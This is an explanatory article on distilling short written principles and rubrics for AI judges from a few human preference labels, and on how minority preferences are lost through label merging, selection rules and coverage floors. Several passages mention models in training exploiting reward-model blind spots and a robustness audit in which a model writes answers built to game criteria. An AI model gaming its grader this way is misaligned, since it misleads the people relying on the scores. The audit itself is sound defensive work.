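# Whose preferences survive when guidance for AI judges is distilled from a few human labels

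## How human comparisons become written guidance for an AI judge

Language models answer many questions that have no answer key, such as how to word an apology, whether a treatment is worth its side effects, or what a city should do about its traffic. To improve these answers, developers usually ask people which ones are better. They show someone two answers to the same prompt, the person picks one, and the developers use many such choices to train the model further. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

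Developers increasingly use a second language model, called a judge, to grade or compare answers in place of people. The judge follows written guidance, and each sentence of that guidance, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", is called a principle. People first wrote the guidance themselves, but software can now extract it from a few dozen labelled comparisons. This raises the question of whether the guidance reflects the preferences of people who disagreed with the majority.

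### From a comparison to a score

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an illustration. Suppose one answer recommends expansion, while the other lays out several positions and recommends none. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label saying which answer someone preferred. Suppose also that ten annotators label this pair, with seven choosing the answer that lays out the positions and three choosing the recommendation.

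Human comparisons lose some detail before anyone counts the labels. Many developers let annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Lambert reports that most then reduce the rating to a simple choice between the answers before training. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

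Next the developer merges the labels. If the developer takes a majority vote of the ten, the pair keeps a single label, and the answer with several positions wins. If the developer records the shares instead, the pair gets a soft label of 70% to 30%, which shows that three people disagreed but not why. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four annotators had labelled each of 648 pairs. They took the majority label and broke ties at random, so a two-two split was recorded as a win for a randomly chosen side. When only one person labels each pair, disagreement survives only as conflicting labels on similar pairs.

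The merged labels can then go one of two ways. The older route trains a reward model: a model that gives any answer a number, so that developers can train another model towards high numbers. Its standard basis is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of two answers, and $P$ is the probability that someone comparing them picks answer $i$. $P$ depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. With a gap of zero, each answer is equally likely to be picked. With a gap of 0.85, answer $i$ is picked about 70% of the time, and with a gap of 2.2, about 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ for the chosen answer over the rejected one.

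The model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. A gap of 0.85 fits both ten people who share a taste but sometimes slip and a group in which seven want to see the options and three want advice. The second case is a contested pair, meaning one on which annotators split because they want different things, but both cases give the same score. If only the majority label is kept, the 70% split is lost too. Training treats the pair as one win, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

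### From labels to written guidance

The newer route turns labels into text. A language model reads labelled pairs and proposes sentences that would explain the choices, and the software keeps the few that best reproduce the labels. This is distillation (a word that elsewhere means training a small model on a large one's output). Findeis and colleagues define the goal precisely: among all lists of at most $n$ principles, find the one under which a judge's choices agree most often with the original labels. The share of labels that the judge gets back is the reconstruction accuracy. In their main AlpacaEval experiment, 65 pairs supplied the entire list. One of their sample principles is "select the more polite output". From a batch of pairs like the one about car-free streets, the guidance might come out as follows:

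- Prefer the answer that sets out more than one reasonable position.
- Prefer the answer that admits uncertainty.
- Prefer the more polite answer.

Anyone can read these lines, dispute them or strike one out. Nobody can do that with the weights of a reward model.

Guidance meant to hold for every prompt is called a constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which people wrote the principles and a language model used a randomly drawn principle to choose between two answers. Findeis and colleagues reverse the method by deriving principles from choices. A rubric is closer to a marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a grader can check independently. Developers usually write one rubric per prompt. Lambert reproduces a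 rubric for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, in which "exactly five" is a hard rule and clear organisation is a softer aim.

The line between a constitution and a rubric is loose, since a rubric can also cover a whole field such as medicine. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat them as the same object at different levels of detail. They describe a constitution as a probability distribution over possible criteria, $P(\mathcal{R})$, fixed before any prompt arrives, and a rubric as a sample from $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, the distribution given the prompt $x$.

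The judge then applies the text. In a comparison it receives the prompt, both answers and the guidance, and names a winner. A widely copied instruction for MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, among other things, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. With a rubric, the judge more often takes one answer at a time and ticks off the criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 machine-written rubrics, turn the ticks into a score with a weighted average:

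$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. An answer that meets criteria weighted 5 and 1 but misses one weighted 3 scores 6/9, or 0.67. Whoever sets the weights settles in advance some disputes about which criteria matter more.

Developers use the judge's verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and, increasingly, to train them. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. A principle drawn from a few dozen pairs can therefore affect how the model is trained on every prompt.

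### Why written criteria have spread since 2025

Reinforcement learning had made rapid progress on tasks where a program can check the answer, mainly mathematics and code. In late 2024 and during 2025, developers looked for ways to extend that progress to other tasks. In Lambert's account, rubrics gave them something nearly checkable for prompts that have no checkable answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a problem with a known solution as a rubric with a single criterion of weight one. Adding more criteria and weights extends the same kind of training to a medical question or an essay.

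The results encouraged others to copy the method. Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, first on answers that their rubrics had selected and then with rubric scores as the reward. Its score on HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the model had been trained on the same kind of grading that the test uses. But the same training also raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, from 5.2 to 74.4.

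Developers also want to see and change what they reward. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object that a reward model reduces complex preferences to one opaque number, and that a model in training can learn to exploit its blind spots. Their judge receives no special training and follows an evaluation policy written entirely in editable text. Experts drafted that text, and a program then edited it repeatedly, keeping the versions under which the judge agreed most often with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. The system outscored strong open reward models on four standard tests. Lambert is less enthusiastic about AI judges in general and places them behind trained reward models on tests of this type, so the case for text rests on readability as well as accuracy.

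Distilling guidance from a few labels also saves money. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, and Chen and colleagues see the prohibitive expense of such work as the direct motive for automating it. Collecting comparisons can be expensive too, and Lambert treats half a million dollars as a smaller contract for preference data. A list of principles drawn from 65 pairs costs almost nothing by comparison.

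### Where a view can drop out

If the three annotators who wanted a recommendation want the same thing on other prompts, they hold a minority view, meaning a consistent preference that fewer than half of the annotators share. They need not belong to a demographic minority, as Wu and Bodhwani note that meaningful differences persist even among people of similar background. A minority view can get lost at four points between the annotators and the verdict.

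A preference can be lost when the annotators are chosen. If none of them wants direct advice, no later step will bring that preference back. Wu and Bodhwani separate the question of whose preferences count from the question of what a system should do with them, and they point out that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey.

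It can happen in the merging of labels, where seven beat three and the majority label keeps no trace of the three.

Distillation can also lose dissent. Even if some dissenting labels remain after merging, short guidance has room for only a few principles, and the software selects them for their agreement with the labels as a whole. Findeis and colleagues call the result "lossy" and add that more than one list can fit the same data.

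Finally, the judge may not act on what the guidance contains. Suppose the list includes both "prefer the answer that sets out several positions" and "prefer the answer that gives clear advice". On the pair about car-free streets, they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles is not a decision rule, because it does not determine which principle wins when two conflict. The list also needs what they call an executor, such as a voting rule, a small program or a language model, to combine the separate verdicts into one decision. Depending on the executor, a minority's principle can be in the guidance and never decide a case.

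Developers might keep more of the labelers' preferences in the judge's verdicts by training on soft labels, fixing an explicit rule for combining principles, reserving a share of the principles for each group, or writing separate guidance for different groups. These procedures could also make the judge worse at its job. A single shared list takes few resources to produce and is easy to inspect. It may also leave out some mistakes that the other procedures would preserve, because some of the dissent in any set of labels is only error.

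### Three senses of pluralism

Whose preferences survive also depends on what it means to keep a view. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that training on human feedback fits models to an average preference and treats variation among people as noise. They define three ways a model could do better.

A model is pluralistic in the Overton sense if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Wu and Bodhwani's example about car-free streets has three positions: expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.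 Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance.

A steerable model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone has chosen for it. For example, if it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it applies that priority throughout its answer. Developers must decide which viewpoints to allow, and defining a viewpoint by a label as broad as a nationality can lead the model to stereotype people.

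A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a particular population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, its answers over many runs divide the same way. This requires a definite population, and the model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. A model can also match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one favouring an option at 80% and the other at 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly, but it is wrong about both groups.

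Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that all three senses concern a set of responses and leave out whether a disagreement stays visible when a user pushes back in conversation.

The definitions describe a model that answers questions, so they apply only indirectly to a judge, which chooses between answers, and the results can look odd. A judge that follows the majority of the ten annotators will reward answers that set out several positions. This will help train a model that is pluralistic in the Overton sense about street policy, but it overrules the three annotators who wanted advice. A steerable judge would use different guidance for those three, and a distributional judge would side with them in about three verdicts out of ten.

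## The case for one short set of criteria learned from a few labels

The simplest way to handle a mixed set of labels is to derive one short list of principles from them and apply it to everyone. One argument for this, which is hard to dispute, is that people can inspect and correct a short text but not a reward model. The other is that human preferences compress well, so a few sentences can convey most of what a large set of labels would teach. Researchers have been testing this second claim since 2024, and their results depend heavily on what they count as a correct verdict.

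### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

The early model for this work is Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues. Timothy Kostolansky, at MIT, proposed a problem of the same name at about the same time, but did not test whether a judge could recover the original labels from the principles. Findeis and colleagues built their method around that test. In symbols, the goal is

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\,\}$$

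Here $c$ is a list of principles, $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels a language model $M$ gives when it follows the list, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. No program can try every list of sentences, so the algorithm builds a list in five steps.

It first generates candidate rules from one labelled pair at a time. By default, it gives the language model two different prompts, because the wording affects the kind of rule the model produces. Given the pair about car-free streets and its majority label, the model might propose "prefer the answer that sets out several positions", "select the more neutral answer" and "avoid answers that push one policy".

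Many candidate principles overlap, so the second step clusters them by meaning. The program converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and groups similar embeddings together. In the third step, it keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group and discards the rest.

In the fourth step, a language model tests each remaining principle separately on every pair. It decides whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second, or is not relevant. The program compares these decisions with the labels and counts how often each principle was correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

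Finally, the program drops principles that do not help to reconstruct the labels. By default it also drops any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, on the reasoning that very specific rules do not generalise. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, which favours principles most annotators would accept, and keeps the top $n$, usually five. A judge can then use this list to label new pairs.

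### The first tests

Findeis and colleagues started with invented data so that they knew the right rules. They made three sets of 30 pairs, with three rules per set and ten pairs per rule. The first set used arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second used ordinary standards, preferring truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed them. A verdict counted as correct if it followed the known rules. They tested the judge on the same 30 pairs that had produced its list.

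They then tested the method on AlpacaEval, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the majority label. The judge applied the list learned from 65 pairs to 65 others. In a second version, the researchers flipped every label. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge for the invented data, and GPT-4o was the judge for the AlpacaEval results below. The last column gives results for a small reward model tuned on the same few pairs.

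| Labels to recover | Judge without guidance | Judge with the learned list | Tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: arbitrary tastes | 37.8% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Invented: ordinary standards | 100% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Invented: reversed standards | 0% | 84.4% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval: majority labels | 72.6% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| AlpacaEval: flipped labels | 26.9% | 66.4% | 38.5% |

The reward model's perfect scores on the invented data mean little because it had memorised the pairs it was tested on. The learned list made GPT-4o slightly worse at matching AlpacaEval's real majority labels. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o focused on the five compressed rules and weighed the answers less finely than it would have without them.

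The flipped labels are stronger evidence for the method. GPT-4o's default judgments mostly contradict them, yet a few sentences of guidance raised its agreement from 27% to 66%, far above the reward model's result with the same 65 pairs. One run cost about $2.20. Using 324 pairs instead did not improve agreement (61%). The best list also worked for two of Anthropic's Claude models, though less well. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39% with lists written by GPT-4o, so a weaker judge may be unable to follow guidance that contradicts its default judgments.

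These results matter for minority views because a minority may well want something that the judge would not choose unprompted, and a short text can evidently convey such a preference to a capable judge. But flipping every label replaces one dominant preference with its opposite without creating any disagreement, so the program was never tested on representing both.

When Findeis and colleagues replaced the testing and filtering steps with a random choice of principles, agreement fell from 66% to 41% on the flipped AlpacaEval labels and from 87% to 52% on the arbitrary tastes. A developer therefore cannot protect rare principles simply by switching the filters off.

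### Choosing criteria for variety

In October 2025, Xie, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba published *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. Their method, first called Auto-Rubric, selects principles on different grounds. It also starts from single pairs, but it checks each proposal immediately. A language model proposes criteria for a pair, and a judge applies them to that same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

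On HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, the share of pairs that the criteria explained rose from 86% to 96% over these revisions. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, it rose from 94% to 99%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to GPT-4's more uniform labelling.

The method then has to reduce a large pool of criteria to a small set. It looks for the set with the highest coding rate, a measure from information theory:

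$$\text{coding rate} = \tfrac12 \log \det\Bigl(I + \frac{G}{m\,\varepsilon^{2}}\Bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the number of chosen criteria, and $G$ is a table of the similarities between them, each computed as the dot product of two embeddings. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much imprecision the encoding allows. The determinant grows with the volume that the embeddings span, which is large when they point in different directions. Adding a near-copy of an existing criterion adds almost no volume.

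If each embedding has length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the value Xie and colleagues used, one criterion alone has a rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, but adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the copy increases $m$ without covering anything new. The program adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when further additions no longer help.

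The program processed the pairs in batches of ten. The gain had turned negative by the sixth batch, and the program stopped after the seventh, at 70 pairs. The method grouped the remaining criteria, about 60 of them, under five headings, such as "Clarity & Structured Presentation".

The coding rate formula doesn't use the labels. It scores a principle higher the more it differs from those already chosen, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI ranks principles by how many more labels they get right than wrong. A criterion drawn from one dissenting pair could therefore stay in the set if its wording is distinctive. But embeddings capture what a sentence is about, so "be brief" and "be thorough" may lie close together, and the program would then treat the second as partly redundant. Even a criterion that is kept among the 60 may have little influence once it is grouped under one of five broad headings.

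The best-known result comes from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models and judges. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 80.91% as a judge using criteria learned from 70 HelpSteer3 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the signals needed for alignment are highly compressible.

The comparison overstates the effect of the 70 pairs. The same judge scored 74.37% with no criteria, so the pairs added about six and a half points. The judge also used a majority of ten votes on each question, which takes more compute than a single pass through a reward model. Guidance from Inverse Constitutional AI brought it to 79.73%, only about a point lower. A stronger Skywork reward model reached 86.50%.

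The meaning of a high score also depends on how "correct" was defined. While the method was learning, the correct answer was the one preferred by HelpSteer3's human annotators or by GPT-4. On RewardBench2, it was the one the benchmark marks as correct, and the questions test areas including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instruction-following. Because people largely agree on standards such as getting arithmetic right, a high score is good evidence that a short text can capture shared standards, but much weaker evidence about a contested question like street policy.

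Two further findings fit that reading. Five runs on different samples of HelpSteer3 gave nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on RewardBench2. Criteria learned from GPT-4's labels averaged 84.4% across four benchmarks, against 84.6% for criteria learned from people's labels. If it hardly matters which pairs are used or whether a person labelled them, the criteria probably contain what nearly all the labels have in common.

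The criteria were also useful in training. Xie and colleagues trained another small model on their judge's verdicts and compared it with published results for the same model trained on Skywork's scores. On Arena-Hard, the Skywork version had a slightly higher win rate, 55.1% to 54.2%. After the benchmark corrected for style, the version trained on the judge's verdicts led by 57.0% to 50.3%. They think this is because the judge's criteria explicitly include clarity and conciseness, so the model gained less from padding its answers.

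### Guidelines backed by stored cases

Five headings leave out unusual cases. *MemAlign*, a tool from the data and AI software company Databricks, gives the judge both a list of guidelines and a file of past examples. An expert reviews some of the judge's verdicts and explains in ordinary language what was wrong with them. The tool distils these comments into general guidelines, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language". It also stores particular examples, especially ones the judge got wrong. For each new case, the judge sees all the guidelines and the most relevant stored examples (five in the company's tests).

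The design is based on the observation that a comment carries more information than a label. If someone marks one customer-service reply as worse, a comment that it was accurate but too cold gives the tool the rule directly, while the label alone gives it very little. In Databricks' tests, comments had a slight advantage over bare labels for about the first five examples, after which the gap narrowed.

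All the performance figures come from the vendor, Databricks. It reports visible improvement after 2 to 10 examples, mainly on answer correctness and on detailed criteria such as the use of humour. On pairwise preferences, the task closest to the street example, the tool sometimes started behind its competitors and caught up after 5 to 10 examples. Processing up to 50 examples cost about three cents and took 40 seconds, while rival programs that rewrite a judge's prompt cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. Judgments counted as correct if they matched the labels in existing benchmarks or, on a dataset from the health company Flo Health, the judgments of medical experts. The tool's accuracy often exceeded 90% on examples it had already seen. On new examples, it was better than its rivals at judging answer correctness and about as good on other tasks.

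MemAlign handles conflicting guidance by letting users delete or overwrite old records, for example when an expert changes their mind or a policy changes. The tool then updates its memory. This is sensible when one person or team has the authority to define a good answer, which is the situation Databricks has in mind. But when two annotators want different things, the tool cannot distinguish an ongoing disagreement from an outdated instruction, and the outcome depends on who edits the records.

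### What an independent audit found

Each of these teams chose its own tests. *PReMISE*, a study from Amazon (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), applied the same audit to six methods of producing general-purpose criteria, including Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and its own method. The audit checked whether the criteria were well formed, whether they predicted preferences, whether different judges applied them consistently, and whether someone could game them. No method did best on all four.

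For the preference test, each method learned criteria from 1,000 pairs in each of four datasets, and judges then applied those criteria to up to 3,000 unseen pairs. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label. Auto-Rubric had the highest average accuracy at 68.7%, compared with 68.6% for the best version of Roy and colleagues' method and 67.5% for Inverse Constitutional AI.

Judges given no criteria did about as well as judges given the best criteria. The study tested three judges with two prompt formats each. In five of the six combinations, the best criteria beat the unguided judge by at most 0.8 points, and in one of those five the unguided judge was ahead. In the sixth, the unguided judge often failed to give a readable verdict. These results agree with the AlpacaEval result, where GPT-4o followed majority taste without a list. They weaken the claim that the preferences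 come from the text of the criteria, since a strong judge may reproduce the average view by default.

The criteria also matched GPT-4's labels better than people's. With the model Kimi K2.5 as judge, the study's own best criteria matched 83% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from GPT-4, and 74%, 64% and 61% of the labels in three human-labeled sets. The mismatches with human labels might reflect carelessness or real differences of opinion, but an accuracy score can't be used to tell which.

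Roy and colleagues also checked how often criteria apply. On UltraFeedback prompts, the average criterion from Inverse Constitutional AI applied 63% of the time, while the average one from their run of Auto-Rubric applied only 3% of the time. Xie and colleagues had reported that their five headings produced a verdict on 72% to 98% of test cases, but they were measuring whether a broad heading led the judge to prefer one response, while Roy and colleagues measured whether each of 20 separate criteria suited the prompt. The 3% figure still suggests that selecting for variety can produce a list in which most criteria don't apply to most prompts.

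The team's method may discard criteria that annotators disagree about. At first it favoured criteria that separated many pairs, and accuracy was 65.0%. Accuracy rose to 68.6% after the researchers dropped criteria on which the preferred answer did not score higher often enough. Their example of a weak criterion is length, which distinguishes many pairs, but the preferred answer scores higher on it only about half the time. A criterion that split annotators evenly would show the same pattern.

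### Where compression works and where it fails

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) tested the compression claim more directly in *Towards Spec Learning*. They adapted Inverse Constitutional AI to turn about 20 preference pairs into a written specification for the model that answers questions, rather than for a judge. They compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to fit preference pairs. DPO used about 1,000 pairs.

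The researchers say the method assumes that the preferences in a field can be reduced to a compact set of explicit principles. This often held in specialised fields. Written specifications from three language models beat DPO, on average, in 69% to 71% of comparisons over seven datasets, which included computer code, mathematics and therapy responses. Using more than 20 pairs brought no reliable gain.

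Those comparisons are a shaky measure of correctness, because another language model picked the winners. That model had chosen the right answer only 60% to 70% of the time on small samples of pairs with known labels. A second test used the datasets' own labels. A judge counted how many of the learned principles each answer satisfied and predicted that the answer satisfying more would win. Averaged over five datasets, the judge was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% without the principles. Nearly all the gain came from one dataset on code security, and the principles made the judge worse on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

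The method did poorly on a dataset of general helpfulness, where people had compared answers to all sorts of requests. Its specification scored 0.55, barely above chance, while DPO scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that preferences are hard to compress into a single set of rules when one label covers many kinds of task. This is the most damaging result so far for using one shared list, because a general-purpose judge has to handle the same kind of mixture.

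### The argument from legibility

The case for short guidance therefore depends more on people being able to read it than on its accuracy. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 labels. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57% of the labels in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and it applied to almost every pair. Principles favouring wordy or redundant answers also appeared in three of six lists learned from AlpacaEval. A reader can delete such a principle from written guidance, but a reward model trained on the same votes could learn the same bias without containing any text to delete.

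Reading the written principles can also show that two groups of annotators differ. A principle favouring answers that put neutrality ahead of information agreed with 58% of the labels to which it applied in PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. The pair about car-free streets involves much the same choice, so the resulting guidance could depend on which group supplied the labels.

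Readable criteria can also be repaired. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another model check whether the trick had worked. Under the original criteria, 46.4% of the tricks worked. They then let a model make small edits of set types, such as adding a cap on the score or a clause about what not to reward. The success rate fell to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. When the checking model flagged a trick, human reviewers agreed only 73% of the time, but anyone can compare the old and new wording and decide whether the change was an improvement.

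Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle that fits the labels need not be the reason anyone had for choosing. They also warn that a list free of harmful principles does not prove that the data are free of harmful biases, because only common biases reliably produce a principle. The most readable format may not work best. When Krishnan and colleagues wrote up the same kind of principles as a flowing description, it won 70% of comparisons with DPO, while a numbered list won 47%.

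Supporters of a single list answer the worry about minorities by pointing to this openness. Findeis and colleagues accept that a learned list can pick up a bias and spread it, and they regard the ability to inspect and edit the list as the way to counter this. The three annotators who wanted a recommendation about car-free streets can read "prefer the answer that sets out more than one reasonable position", object to it, and propose adding "unless the user asks for a recommendation". The developer can then run the judge again with the new wording and see which verdicts change. This helps only if the annotators get to see the list and the developer is willing to listen, and the software guarantees neither. But the annotators would have a specific sentence to argue about, whereas with a reward model they could only supply more labels and hope that retraining shifted the scores.

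## How a minority view drops out, step by step

Annotators can object to a sentence they dislike in the guidance, but they are less likely to notice a missing one. The program may have generated the principle they wanted and then discarded it. An invented example shows how this happens.

Suppose a developer collects 70 preference pairs and has one annotator, drawn at random, label each pair. On 56 of them, all annotators would choose the same answer. The other 14 are contested pairs like the one about car-free streets, where one answer sets out several positions and the other makes a recommendation. On these, 70% of annotators always prefer the answer that sets out several positions, and 30% always prefer the one that makes a recommendation.

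Fourteen contested pairs out of 70 is realistic. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels in two datasets and found that annotators preferred different answers on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. These figures leave out splits where nobody felt strongly. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs. Some splits in real data come from mistakes, but in the example every label is sincere.

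### Proposed, counted and dropped

Inverse Constitutional AI works from one pair at a time, so it can propose "prefer the answer that gives a clear recommendation" if at least one of the 14 contested pairs was labeled by someone in the minority. The chance of that is $1 - 0.7^{14}$, or 99.3%, so the program will almost certainly propose the minority's principle.

The minority's principle usually drops out when the program tests it against the labels. On average, it will be right on 4.2 of the 14 contested pairs and wrong on 9.8, for a score of −5.6 (correct minus incorrect). The majority's principle will score +5.6. Findeis and colleagues keep only principles that help to reconstruct the labels, so they would drop the minority's. It scores higher than the majority's only if the minority happens to have labelled at least eight of the 14 pairs, which has a probability of about 3%. Another 6%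 of the time, the labels split seven to seven and neither principle helps.

Developers often try to get better labels by asking several people about each pair and keeping the majority label. This makes things worse for the minority. With three annotators per pair, the minority's label wins only if at least two of the three hold the minority view:

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

The minority makes up 30% of the annotators, but its preference now prevails on only 21.6% of the contested pairs. With five annotators per pair, the figure is 16.3%.

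| Data collected | Contested pairs with the minority's label | Minority's principle: expected right and wrong | Chance that it comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 pairs, one annotator each | 30% | 4.2 and 9.8 | 3% |
| 70 pairs, majority of three | 21.6% | 3.0 and 11.0 | 0.4% |
| 70 pairs, majority of five | 16.3% | 2.3 and 11.7 | 0.06% |
| 700 pairs, one annotator each | 30% | 42 and 98 | under 0.0001% |

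### Luck and the selection rule

Sampling is one of two effects behind these figures. When there are only a few labels, the result depends partly on who happened to label which pair. With 20 pairs, four of them contested, the minority's principle would come out ahead 8% of the time. That is no fairer, since the majority's principle would then be dropped. More data reduces the role of chance.

The other effect comes from the selection rule, and it grows with more data. Ranking principles by correct minus incorrect verdicts gives a negative expected score to any view held by fewer than half of the annotators. A view held by 45% would get a positive score 26% of the time with 14 contested pairs, but only 10% of the time with 140. If a developer worries that 70 pairs are too few to represent everyone and collects 700 under the same rule, the minority view becomes more likely to drop out.

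Both effects seem to occur in real data. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the "more concise and structured" answer on 7,490 pairs from PRISM, the collection of conversations on controversial topics. The principle applied to 95% of the pairs and agreed with 43% of those labels, roughly 3,000 for and 4,100 against, so a ranking by net score would discard it. Yet a separate list of principles learned from annotators born in one region strongly favoured concise answers. That list came from only 30 pairs, and in all of them the annotators had preferred one particular model, so it may not reflect the group's taste in general. It still shows that a preference can be consistent within a subset of the data and lose in the pooled count.

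In AlpacaEval, the same principle agreed with 47% of the labels to which it applied. Such a principle has about a three in ten chance of agreeing with more labels than it contradicts in a random sample of 65 pairs, the number used to learn each list. Half of the lists learned from AlpacaEval favoured wordy or redundant answers, but one included a principle favouring concise ones. Findeis and colleagues take this as a sign that many labels in the data favour brevity. That may be true, but which of the two preferences got into a given list was probably luck.

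### Why the overall score hides the loss

Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of success, barely reflects any of this. Suppose a judge is right on all 56 uncontested pairs and sides with the majority on all 14 contested ones. It will match 65.8 of the 70 labels on average, or 94%, so ignoring the minority completely lowers its accuracy by six points.

The average understates how much the judge's agreement differs between people. If someone from the majority labelled all 70 pairs, the judge would agree with every label, but if someone from the minority did, it would agree with only 80%. This 20-point difference lowers the average by only six points because the minority is small.

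A judge designed to be fairer would score lower on this measure. If it sided with the minority at random on 30% of the contested pairs, it would match each of those labels with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and its overall score would fall to 91.6%. Merging labels raises the score of the judge that ignores the minority. That judge scores 95.7% against the majority of three annotators and 96.7% against the majority of five. Its score rises because merging leaves fewer dissenting labels for it to get wrong, not because the guidance has improved.

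Six points are also easy to miss. When Findeis and colleagues repeated their experiment on flipped AlpacaEval labels with six different samples, the standard deviation was 7.7 points. Clifford and colleagues found that lists with substantially different content can reconstruct the same labels equally well. Two lists with the same score may therefore treat a minority quite differently, and to find out, a developer has to calculate the score separately for that minority.

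### Principles lost before the count

Some principles are dropped before ranking because they apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, the minimum set by Inverse Constitutional AI. The principle about recommendations applies to 14 of the 70 pairs, so it passes. A principle that applied to only six would be dropped even if every annotator agreed with it.

The floor excludes some principles that address serious concerns. The principle of choosing an answer that "promotes divisive political statements" applied to only 6.6% of the PRISM pairs, and about 61% of the labels on those pairs went against it. The opposite principle, avoiding such statements, would therefore have fitted most of the relevant labels and still fallen below the floor. In Chatbot Arena, the principle applied to fewer than 2% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that social and cultural biases often affect small subsets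 of the data, and that finding them would take more data, more candidate principles and examining principles below the top of the ranking.

The floor is useful, though, because the method can produce very narrow principles. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran it in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, it produced principles such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Clifford and colleagues likewise found that many candidates applied to almost no pairs. But a coverage count can't distinguish a rule about hot sauce from a rule about political division, because both rarely apply.

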